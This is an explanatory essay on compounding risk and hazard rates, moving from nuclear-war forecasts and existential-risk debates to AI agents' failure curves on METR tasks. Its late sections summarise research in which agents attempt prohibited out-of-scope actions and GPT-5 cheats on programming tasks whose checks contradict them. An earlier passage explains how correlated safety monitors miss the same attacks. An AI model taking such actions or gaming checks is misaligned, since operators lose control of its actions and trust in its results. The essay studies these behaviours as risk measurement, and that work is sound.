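*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the same reasoning to expert estimates of nuclear war. An article and a widely shared graph had converted a yearly probability of about 1 percent into a probability of more than half for the century by treating each year as another toss of the same coin. But the yearly risk of war is a guess, unlike the known odds of a fair coin, so fifty years of peace should lower the estimate. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, the coin-flip calculation gives a 0.6 percent chance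 of avoiding war for a century. A model that starts from the same 5 percent and revises it after each peaceful year gives 17 percent. With more realistic inputs, the probability of war within the century is 76 percent by the first method and 57 percent by the second.

A reader of that post added that the total chance of disaster can't exceed the chance that the hazard exists at all, however long one waits. This may explain why the yearly rate implied by the 2026 expert panel's medians for rapid progress (1, 5 and 10 percent by 2030, 2050 and 2100) halves after 2050. A 13 percent chance of a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, with an 87 percent chance of no hazard, gives 1.1, 5.0 and 10.1 percent by the same years. The panel's numbers therefore fit a constant hazard at least as well as a falling one. We can't tell from the answers which of these, if either, the experts had in mind.

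### Why the hazard of a mixture falls

The result holds for any mixture of constant hazards. After t years without a failure, the weight of each possible rate λ is proportional to its original weight times e^(−λt). The expected hazard is the average of the rates under these new weights, and its derivative with respect to t is minus their variance under the same weights. A variance can't be negative, so the expected hazard never rises, and it stays level only when a single rate is possible. In the example, the variance at the start is 0.0006, so the expected hazard drops by 0.06 percentage points in the first year, from 2.55 to 2.49 percent.

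Frank Proschan published a well-known example of the effect in 1963. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected cases in which it misleads people who study populations. Released convicts reoffend less often the longer they have been out. This decline would appear even if none of them reformed, provided that 80 percent had a constant hazard of 6 percent per unit of time and the rest a constant hazard of 1 percent. The observed rate would start at 5 percent and fall to 1.4 percent after 75 units, because most of the higher-risk group would have gone back to prison. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises the same possibility for AI agents whose failure rate seems to fall during a task.

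Selection of this kind can even hide a growing danger. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's cases, the hazard rises steadily in both of two groups, but the rate for the whole population drops sharply for a while as the frailer group dies out. Similarly, if operators shut down the worst AI systems after their first accident, a regulator who tracks incidents across many deployments could see the overall rate fall while every remaining system becomes more dangerous.

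The reason is slightly different for a single system, because no weak members drop out and only the forecaster's opinion changes. Whether that change is justified depends on whether the years without a failure tested the system and whether the system has stayed the same.

In 1998, Peter Sozou used the same mathematics to explain how people and animals discount future rewards. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, a constant and known risk of losing a promised reward justifies reducing its value by the same proportion for each unit of delay. If the risk is unknown, each possible rate has to count according to its probability. When low rates are the most probable and the probability of higher ones shrinks exponentially, with an average rate of k, the chance that the reward survives to time t is

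1 / (1 + kt).

This probability falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For an average of 5 percent a year over a century, it is 1/6, the same 17 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war as before. The formula matches the one in the previous section for a system tested without failures, with a = 1 and b = 1/k.

Forecasts with the same first-year risk can differ greatly over long periods, depending on how the forecaster spreads belief across possible rates. With an average hazard of 2.55 percent a year, the chance of failure within a century is 72 percent if belief is spread in Sozou's way, 54 percent in the two-account example, and 92 percent if the rate is known. A comment on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk already include uncertainty about the rate, so treating them as known rates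 makes the risk build up too fast.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Estimation errors also build up differently depending on whether there is a fresh draw each year or one draw for all years. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1 percent per month, and a forecaster's estimate for each month is typically off by 0.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of months. If the forecaster makes the same error every month, the error in the total grows in proportion to the number of months.

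| Months | True cumulative hazard | Typical error, independent | Typical error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.17 points | 0.6 points |
| 60 | 6.0% | 0.39 points | 3.0 points |

After five years, independent errors come to about 6 percent of the total, while a shared error is still 50 percent of it. Most real cases lie in between, but even a modest shared component can make up most of the error in the total. If the errors for any two months have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error in the total stays above 25 percent however many months the forecast covers.

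The most worrying shared error is a route to failure that nobody thought of. Suppose a safety team lists every route to catastrophe it can find and correctly estimates their combined hazard at 0.1 percent per month, but misses one route that adds another 0.1 percent. The team would forecast a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe over five years, when the true chance is 11.3 percent. Adding breakpoints would not help, because the same route is missing from every interval. Averaging the forecasts of ten teams would not help either if they had all read the same literature and overlooked the same route.

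Independent errors also cancel less well when they are proportional. If a forecaster is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low in any given month, the true hazard is either a third of the estimate or three times the estimate. These average to 1.67 times the estimate, so over many months the true total will be about 67 percent above the forecast. To avoid this, the monthly figure has to be the forecaster's mean estimate of the hazard. Published forecasts are often medians, which are lower than the mean when the possible errors are lopsided in this way.

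An uncertain rate is itself a shared error, because the system has either the high rate every year or the low rate every year. If the rate were instead redrawn each year as either 0.1 or 5 percent, the chance of failure over 20 years would be 39.6 percent, almost exactly what the average hazard gives. Because the system keeps one rate throughout, the chance is 33 percent. The forecaster is also much less sure of this figure, since the true chance is either 2 percent or 63 percent.

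### Many copies of one system

Copies can take the place of years in these calculations. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers N people or organisations that could each end civilisation with a probability P per year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives y years is

(1 − P)^(N × y).

If each actor poses the same annual risk P, the total risk depends only on the number of actors N times the number of years y, so a thousand actors for one year are as dangerous as one actor for a thousand years. Civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.693/(N × P) years, which is 693 years for a thousand actors who each pose a one-in-a-million annual risk.

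Copies of an AI model are not independent in this way, because they share the same weights. We can still bound the chance that at least one of N copies fails within a period, without knowing how strongly their failures are linked. If each copy fails with probability F, that chance is at least F, because one copy failing is enough. It is at most N × F, or 1 if that is smaller, and it reaches N × F only if no two copies ever fail in the same period.

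Those limits hold however the copies are linked. If the copies have the same flaws, one failure should make the others more likely, and the upper limit then falls to the figure for independent copies, 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 1,000 copies and an F of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one failure lies between 0.1 and 63 percent. A simple way to estimate where the chance lies in that range is to assume that part of each copy's risk comes from a common cause that makes every copy fail at once, and that the rest is independent.

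| Share of each copy's risk from the common cause | Chance that at least one copy fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | practically zero |
| Half | 39% | 0.05% |
| Nine tenths | 10% | 0.09% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On average one copy fails in every row. The link only affects whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Whether it raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on what a catastrophe requires. If a single failed copy is enough, such as one that helps a terrorist make a weapon, links between copies reduce the risk. If a catastrophe requires hundreds of copies to act wrongly together, it is practically impossible when failures are independent but a real danger when they share a cause.

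A shared but unknown failure rate also links copies, though less strongly. Suppose all copies have the same hazard, either 0.1 or 5 percent a year, as in the earlier example of a system with two possible hazards. Twenty copies running for a year then have a 33 percent chance of at least one failure, the same as one copy running for 20 years.

Developers also use several systems together so that one may catch what another misses. The danger here is that all of them fail at once, so a positive link between their failures raises the risk instead of lowering it. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 will both miss one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they always miss the same attacks. A developer who builds both monitors from the same model has reason to expect a rate closer to one in 100.

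Even when their parts fail independently, backup systems don't have a constant hazard. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine that runs as long as either of two components works, with hazards of 10 and 5 percent per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the components could be two safeguards that attackers eventually learn to defeat permanently. The chance of losing both in the first year is under 0.5 percent. The pair's hazard rises to 5 percent after 14 years and peaks at about 5.5 percent before falling back. It is then higher than the hazard of the better safeguard alone, because after many years a pair that hasn't failed usually has only one working safeguard, which may be the worse one.

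A forecast extrapolated from the first year, when there was almost no risk, would be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A record without failures gives little warning of this, because losing the first safeguard has no visible effect. To detect the loss, the developer would have to test each safeguard separately.

### Thorstad on cumulative and period risk

A dispute about the value of preventing human extinction also depends on compounding. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, for a total of about 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^(−8)) would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation wrongly treats two kinds of risk as one. His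 argument, which counts only extinction, has five steps.

1. Bostrom multiplies the reduction by all 10^16 lives. That is correct only for the cumulative risk over the whole billion years.
2. The danger recurs. If each of N centuries has a period risk r, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and here N is ten million.
3. Lowering the cumulative risk by 10^(−8) means that humanity ends up with at least that chance of surviving the billion years. For this, r can be no more than about two in a million.
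4. Many people who share Bostrom's concerns put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. It would have to become about 100,000 times smaller, and stay there.
5. People today can influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but hardly the risk a million centuries from now.

A reduction that looks tiny as a cumulative risk is therefore enormous as a period risk, and Thorstad concludes that we should judge proposals by the period risk they can change. (The paper gives the limit in the third step as 1.6 in a million. The formula gives 1.8, which makes no difference to the argument.)

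A second example is a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents by 1 percent. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that it might cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of human life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad calculates that if all causes together carry a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, most of those years would never happen anyway, and the lowest cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the biological risk only in the present century, the cost is at least $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

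Readers quickly challenged the constant rate in the second step. In the discussion of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a version of the argument posted online, Joe Benton suggested that humanity may face a few dangerous centuries followed by a long safe period. Dan Keys gave an example in which humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 percent chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the first figure from 1 percent to 1.01 percent would then add 10^(−8) to the chance of surviving the whole period, without having to make each of ten million centuries 100,000 times safer.

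Thorstad answered that a constant rate can stand for an average over centuries if the risk varies little between them, but is a bad idea otherwise. A claim that the rate will fall needs an argument. On the usual account, technology causes most of the danger and is advancing fast, which gives little reason to expect the danger to fade. Thorstad wrote that assigning a probability to a safe future also needs an argument and cannot replace one.

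Uncertainty about the rate weakens the argument even if the rate never changes. Under a known risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. If a forecaster is 99 percent sure of that figure but gives a 1 percent chance to a constant risk of one in a million per century, the expected number of centuries within the next billion years rises to about 10,000, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. The average risk per century falls only from 20 to 19.8 percent, so a forecaster who compounded that average would still expect about four centuries.

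*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this reasoning against Thorstad. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the yearly figure was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally credible should give humanity an 18 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Compounding the average of the two rates would instead give 0.4 percent.

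The essay also argues that some dangers may not exist. A superintelligent AI, for example, is either possible or not, and we don't run that risk again every year. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why it was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the reply was that this was a subjective judgement, the kind of number Thorstad had objected to. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) assumes less. Even with a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance of surviving to reach it after escaping one disaster, the value of preventing that disaster falls only a hundredfold.

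Thorstad is right that the two kinds of risk are easy to confuse, and these replies don't refute the fifth step. Work done this century mainly changes the chance of surviving it, and the long-run value of that change depends on the chance of surviving afterwards. If that later chance is 1 percent, cutting this century's risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point adds Bostrom's 10^(−8) to the chance of long-run survival. If every later century carries a known 20 percent risk, even removing this century's risk adds practically nothing. The disagreement is about how much credence to give a very low future hazard, which compounding can't settle.

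### The same evidence and very different totals

Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez measured how much such choices can change a forecast of the probability that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within a thousand years. The study compares three kinds of hazard. In the first, a dangerous period is followed by a safer one. In the second, civilisation moves at random between states, some of which lead to collapse. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop.

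All three models use the same evidence: a bound on natural extinction risk based on humanity's 200,000 years of survival, and forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median estimates for the thousand years still ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent. That range was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and almost all of it came from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long period mostly reflects what its author assumed about the shape of the hazard.

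Part of the problem is that the tournament asked forecasters about extinction, not collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter for how closely the two are related, but the data could not determine it, so its estimate stayed close to the prior.

A much simpler calculation using the 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress gives a rough check of the main finding. Each row of this table matches the medians for 2050 and 2100 to within a tenth of a point and continues to the year 3000.

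| Assumption about the hazard | Chance of catastrophe by 3000 |
|---|---|
| After 2100, it drops to a natural rate of one in 87,000 a year | 11% |
| A 13% chance of a constant 2% a year, otherwise none | 13% |
| The 2050–2100 rate of 0.11% a year continues | 66% |
| From 0.11% a year in 2100, it doubles every century | over 99.9% |

The panel's answers alone give no basis for choosing between these rows. The third is as much an assumption as the others, though it looks the most neutral because it extends the last known rate. A comment on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests, as a rough limit, that a constant risk of 1 in n per period becomes implausible when extended far beyond n periods. At one in 10,000 a year, a civilisation that had already survived two million years would have about a 10^(−43) chance of surviving a third million, although its record suggests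 that it is very hard to destroy.

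## Does an AI agent fail at a constant rate during a task?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the 2026 panel considered, so nobody can check a constant hazard against such events. It can be checked against ordinary failures, which are common. AI agents, which work through a job on their own with tools such as a code editor, often fail at programming tasks in harmless ways, such as writing a program that doesn't pass its tests. Researchers have published the results of tens of thousands of attempts, and these are the best-measured test of a constant hazard on AI systems. Exposure here is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not elapsed time.

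### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score as passed or failed. The 228 tasks in its suite take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It relies on an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that lack usable human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

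Each agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50 percent time horizon. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, h was 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

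Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Success then falls by half with every additional h minutes:

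S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work, because it must get through both days. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

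If the hazard is constant, the task length that an agent can complete 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon, and the length for 99 percent should be about a seventieth of that horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. Judged by eye, the constant hazard fitted about as well as METR's curve with one fewer parameter, but Ord made no formal comparison.

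The results for human workers did not fit a constant hazard. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent still succeeded at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25 percent as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4 percent. The human results were therefore even further from a constant hazard than Ord thought. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability. He added in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could distort the curves for AI agents in the same way.

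### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely. The shape κ sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Doubling a task's length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^κ, which is about 1.5 when κ is 0.6. With that shape, an agent that has a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 35 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

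Hamilton found a Weibull shape of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, with every model below 1. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their shape was no closer to the human one. Hamilton took this to mean that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors. However, the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and the logistic fitted slightly better in a combined analysis.

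Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate because of this consistent result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he wrote that agents' hazard rates probably fall during a task. If so, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones.

The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. The table below compares success rates for an invented agent with a horizon of two hours. The Weibull has a shape parameter of 0.6, and the logistic has the same slope as the Weibull at two hours.

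| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| 1 hour | 70.7% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

Between one and four hours, the last two columns differ by one percentage point, which no realistic test would detect. The Weibull gives twice as many failures as the logistic at one minute, and one-fifth as many successes at 40 hours.

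For short tasks, the chance of failure under both curves is roughly proportional to a power of the task's length. Cutting that chance tenfold requires a task 46 times shorter under this Weibull, but 16 times shorter under this logistic. The longest task that the agent completes 99 percent of the time is 6 seconds under the Weibull and 29 seconds under the logistic. Ord reports a wider gap in the curves fitted to METR's data, where the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows which is right.

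More data of the same kind would do little to show which of the two curves fits better. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks if failure rates on easy tasks are around 0.01 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could change the result.

Easy tasks also influence the estimate for hard ones. METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the record, yet the model's estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few actual failures there flatten the whole curve. With those failures removed, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

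METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks that would take people much longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks can help distinguish the curves at 40 hours, but distinguishing them at 99 percent reliability requires very large numbers of short tasks.

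### Unequal tasks can produce the same curve

Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, and some two-hour tasks are much easier for an agent than others. If the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the combined curve looks like a single falling hazard. Hamilton and Ord instead read the curve as the history of one task, with the hazard falling as the agent works. In November 2026 Zhao worked out what a mixture of constant hazards implies for time horizons.

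If failure rates differ enough between tasks, a constant hazard within each task can produce any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Zhao simulated one such case, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the shapes of leading models in Hamilton's analysis. Hazards that rise during each task can also produce these curves. A fitted shape of 0.6 across tasks is only a lower limit for the shape within them, which could be 0.6, 1 or 3.

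Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for agents. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had been a fair coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

Repeated runs can also help to correct for this variety. Suppose a task has cumulative hazard H for a certain agent. One run succeeds with probability e^(−H), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2H). Two successes on this task are therefore as likely as one success on a task with twice the cumulative hazard. That second task is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k describes the shape of the hazard within tasks. This makes it twice as long if the hazard is constant, but less than twice as long if the hazard rises, because the extra risk accumulates sooner.

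A researcher can therefore estimate k by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two. The three hazards in the next table all give the same logistic curve for single runs, with a β of 0.8. The last column is for tasks at the 50 percent horizon.

| Hazard within a task | k | Length with twice the cumulative hazard | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% |
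| Constant | 1 | 2 times | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times | 43% |

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If a faulty server makes several runs fail together, their outcomes will match more often than those of independent runs would, and the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't.

### The same steps in a longer task

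Even a correct k describes what happens during a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Under it, the first hour of a two-hour job carries the same risk as a comparable one-hour job. METR's data can't test this directly because they never include the same task at two lengths. A single survival curve can fit any results in which success falls with length, whatever happened in the early steps of the longer tasks.

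Zhao tested the assumption with a task that can be made any length. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, and a computer can check every step. Zhao ran four experiments, writing down the design and main tests before seeing the results. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each problem eight times at each length.

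In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on 24-step problems. When the same problems continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs.

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Loss of accuracy in the longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
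| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments. In the replication, under the settings Qwen's developers recommend, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task had 24 steps and 13.4 percent when it had 48.

The third experiment split the 9.5-point loss by cause. Longer lists of coefficients in the prompt took away 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). Asking for more steps took away another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. An extra sentence in some of the prompts seemed to help slightly, which accounts for the remaining difference. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the longer lists explained about half of the loss, and asking for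 more steps also had a clear effect.

Zhao also compared the two halves of each long run, which does not require the prefix assumption. If the hazard stays constant or falls, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall was 13 points when comparing 48 and 96 steps. The hazard was therefore higher in the second half for at least some problems.

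When Zhao instead gave Qwen the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct 24th value, Qwen's failure rate returned to its level on the short task. If this holds for real work, splitting a long job into separate pieces would reduce the hazard, but someone would have to check each result before starting the next piece.

These experiments tested two small models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or real agent work. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails on METR's tasks.

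### METR's runs, analysed again

Zhao then applied the method of repeated runs to METR's two published data releases, which partly overlap. The first has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Zhao focused on the models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, five in the first release and ten in the second. The newest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, entered METR's data in February 2026.

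Zhao repeated the estimate for more than 600 combinations of model and method. A 95 percent interval for k entirely below 1 would be clear evidence of a falling hazard, and no combination produced one. The hazard could still be falling, and the combinations share much of their data, so they are far from 600 separate tests.

Some results point to a rising hazard. The estimate of k for GPT-5 was 3.7 in the first release and 2.2 in the second. Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, to avoid faults that affect runs launched together. The interval for k then lay entirely above 1 for all five leading models in the first release, and for three of the five models with enough data in the second. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses also found shape parameters above 1 after correcting for unequal tasks.

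The result is less certain when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. Three of the five models in the first release still show a rising hazard, but none of the ten in the second does. Zhao could not establish why. The tasks with measured times may differ from the others, or errors in the estimated times may affect the result.

The failure of the prefix assumption also makes k too high. If longer tasks make early steps harder, success falls faster with length than the hazard within a run alone would cause. In the arithmetic pilot, final results at the two lengths gave a k of 7.4, while the step-by-step record within runs gave 3.8. In one simple model the two effects add, so a k of 2 from METR's data could reflect a constant hazard, with a shape of 1, plus an equally large effect of length. The argument that the curve across tasks shows an agent's hazard falling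 has therefore failed, and it remains unknown whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during METR's tasks.

### Human minutes as a unit of exposure

Ord's model also assumes that every minute of human work exposes the agent to the same risk. Nguyen and Fithian tested a related idea by estimating how difficult each of METR's tasks is for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk per minute of human work were constant, an agent that completes 95 percent of 2-minute tasks would complete only 46 percent of 30-minute tasks. Their estimates imply a much smaller drop. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

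Measuring human time is also difficult. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon, and therefore the hazard per human-minute, by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

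An alternative is to count the agent's own steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length and compared three ways success might decline: a constant chance of failure at each step, a straight-line decline, and a collapse beyond a threshold. A constant chance of failure fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The type of task affected the rate of decline nearly as much as the model did.

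This is the best support for a constant hazard, but the comparison did not include a Weibull curve, so it did not test a rate that changes gradually. The curves also compare success at different task lengths, so they do not show whether early steps become harder in longer tasks. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does not assume a shape for the hazard. Its agents could claim a reward at any of 20 steps, and it estimates a separate hazard of claiming at each step, given that the agent has not claimed before.

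### When completion, stopping and overstepping compete

For some safety questions, an agent's attempts are a more natural unit than minutes. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models the ways an agent's run can end as competing hazards. On each attempt, the agent completes the task with probability s, stops safely with probability g, or succeeds at an out-of-scope action, one its operator never allowed, with probability e. Otherwise it tries again, up to a limit of K attempts.

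Completion and safe stopping protect against an out-of-scope action because they end the exposure. Write h for the total s + g + e (not METR's horizon). If all three probabilities are constant, the chance of an out-of-scope action within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The term in brackets is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are out of scope.

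Suppose the agent never stops safely and, on each attempt, is as likely to take an out-of-scope action as to complete the task. If both probabilities are 1 percent per attempt, the chance of an out-of-scope action within ten attempts is 9 percent. If both are 10 percent, it is 45 percent. With unlimited attempts, it would be 50 percent in both cases. A forecast therefore needs the size of the two probabilities and the number of attempts, not only the ratio between the probabilities.

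Ignoring the other ways a run can end would overstate the risk. With a 10 percent hazard of an out-of-scope action on each attempt and nothing else to end the run, the chance of such an action within ten attempts would be 65 percent. In the second case, adding a 10 percent chance of stopping safely on each attempt lowers the risk from 45 percent to 32 percent, even though the hazard on each attempt is unchanged.

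An operator can also solve the formula for the largest acceptable number of attempts. If the total risk must stay within 5 percent, the agent may make five attempts in the first case and none in the second, where a single attempt already carries a 10 percent risk. Bouke stresses that this limit on attempts holds only if the hazards stay constant and do not depend on how many attempts remain. An agent that knows it is about to run out of attempts might behave differently.

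The hazard e is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope multiplied by the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs but carried them out in 41 percent. A developer who recorded only the second figure could mistake the effect of barriers for good behaviour by the agent, and would underestimate incidents after moving it to a less protected environment.

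To see whether researchers collect the numbers this model needs, Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Seventy-nine did not distinguish an agent that used up its attempts from one that failed, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its limit. Only 26 published any step-by-step records, and no evaluation provided everything needed to estimate all the competing hazards.

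Some of these counts depend on judgement. When a second reader coded a sample of 30 evaluations, the two readers agreed on the unit of an attempt only half the time. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those with step-by-step records. None with such records met all the conditions, even when every unclear answer was counted in the evaluation's favour.

Published results can still show that safe stopping matters. Bouke cites a test whose programming tasks contradicted their own checks, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 refer a task to a human reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent. But the test did not record how often the model used this option, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 cheated less because it stopped first or because the option changed its behaviour in other ways.

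### From task failures to catastrophes

A catastrophic failure may have nothing in common with a program that fails its tests, so METR's curves are not a sound basis for estimating a catastrophe rate. But the difficulties in measuring ordinary failures would be worse for rare ones. For the invented agent with a two-hour horizon, the Weibull and logistic curves are almost identical between one and four hours, but their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of about five. At 99.9999 percent reliability, or one failure in a million, the horizons differ by a factor of more than 300. If a forecaster fitted a curve to common failures and extended it that far, the result would depend mainly on the choice of curve.

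The unit of exposure can matter as much. If the hazard is constant per task or per hour of human work, monthly risk rises when the agent does more work in a month.

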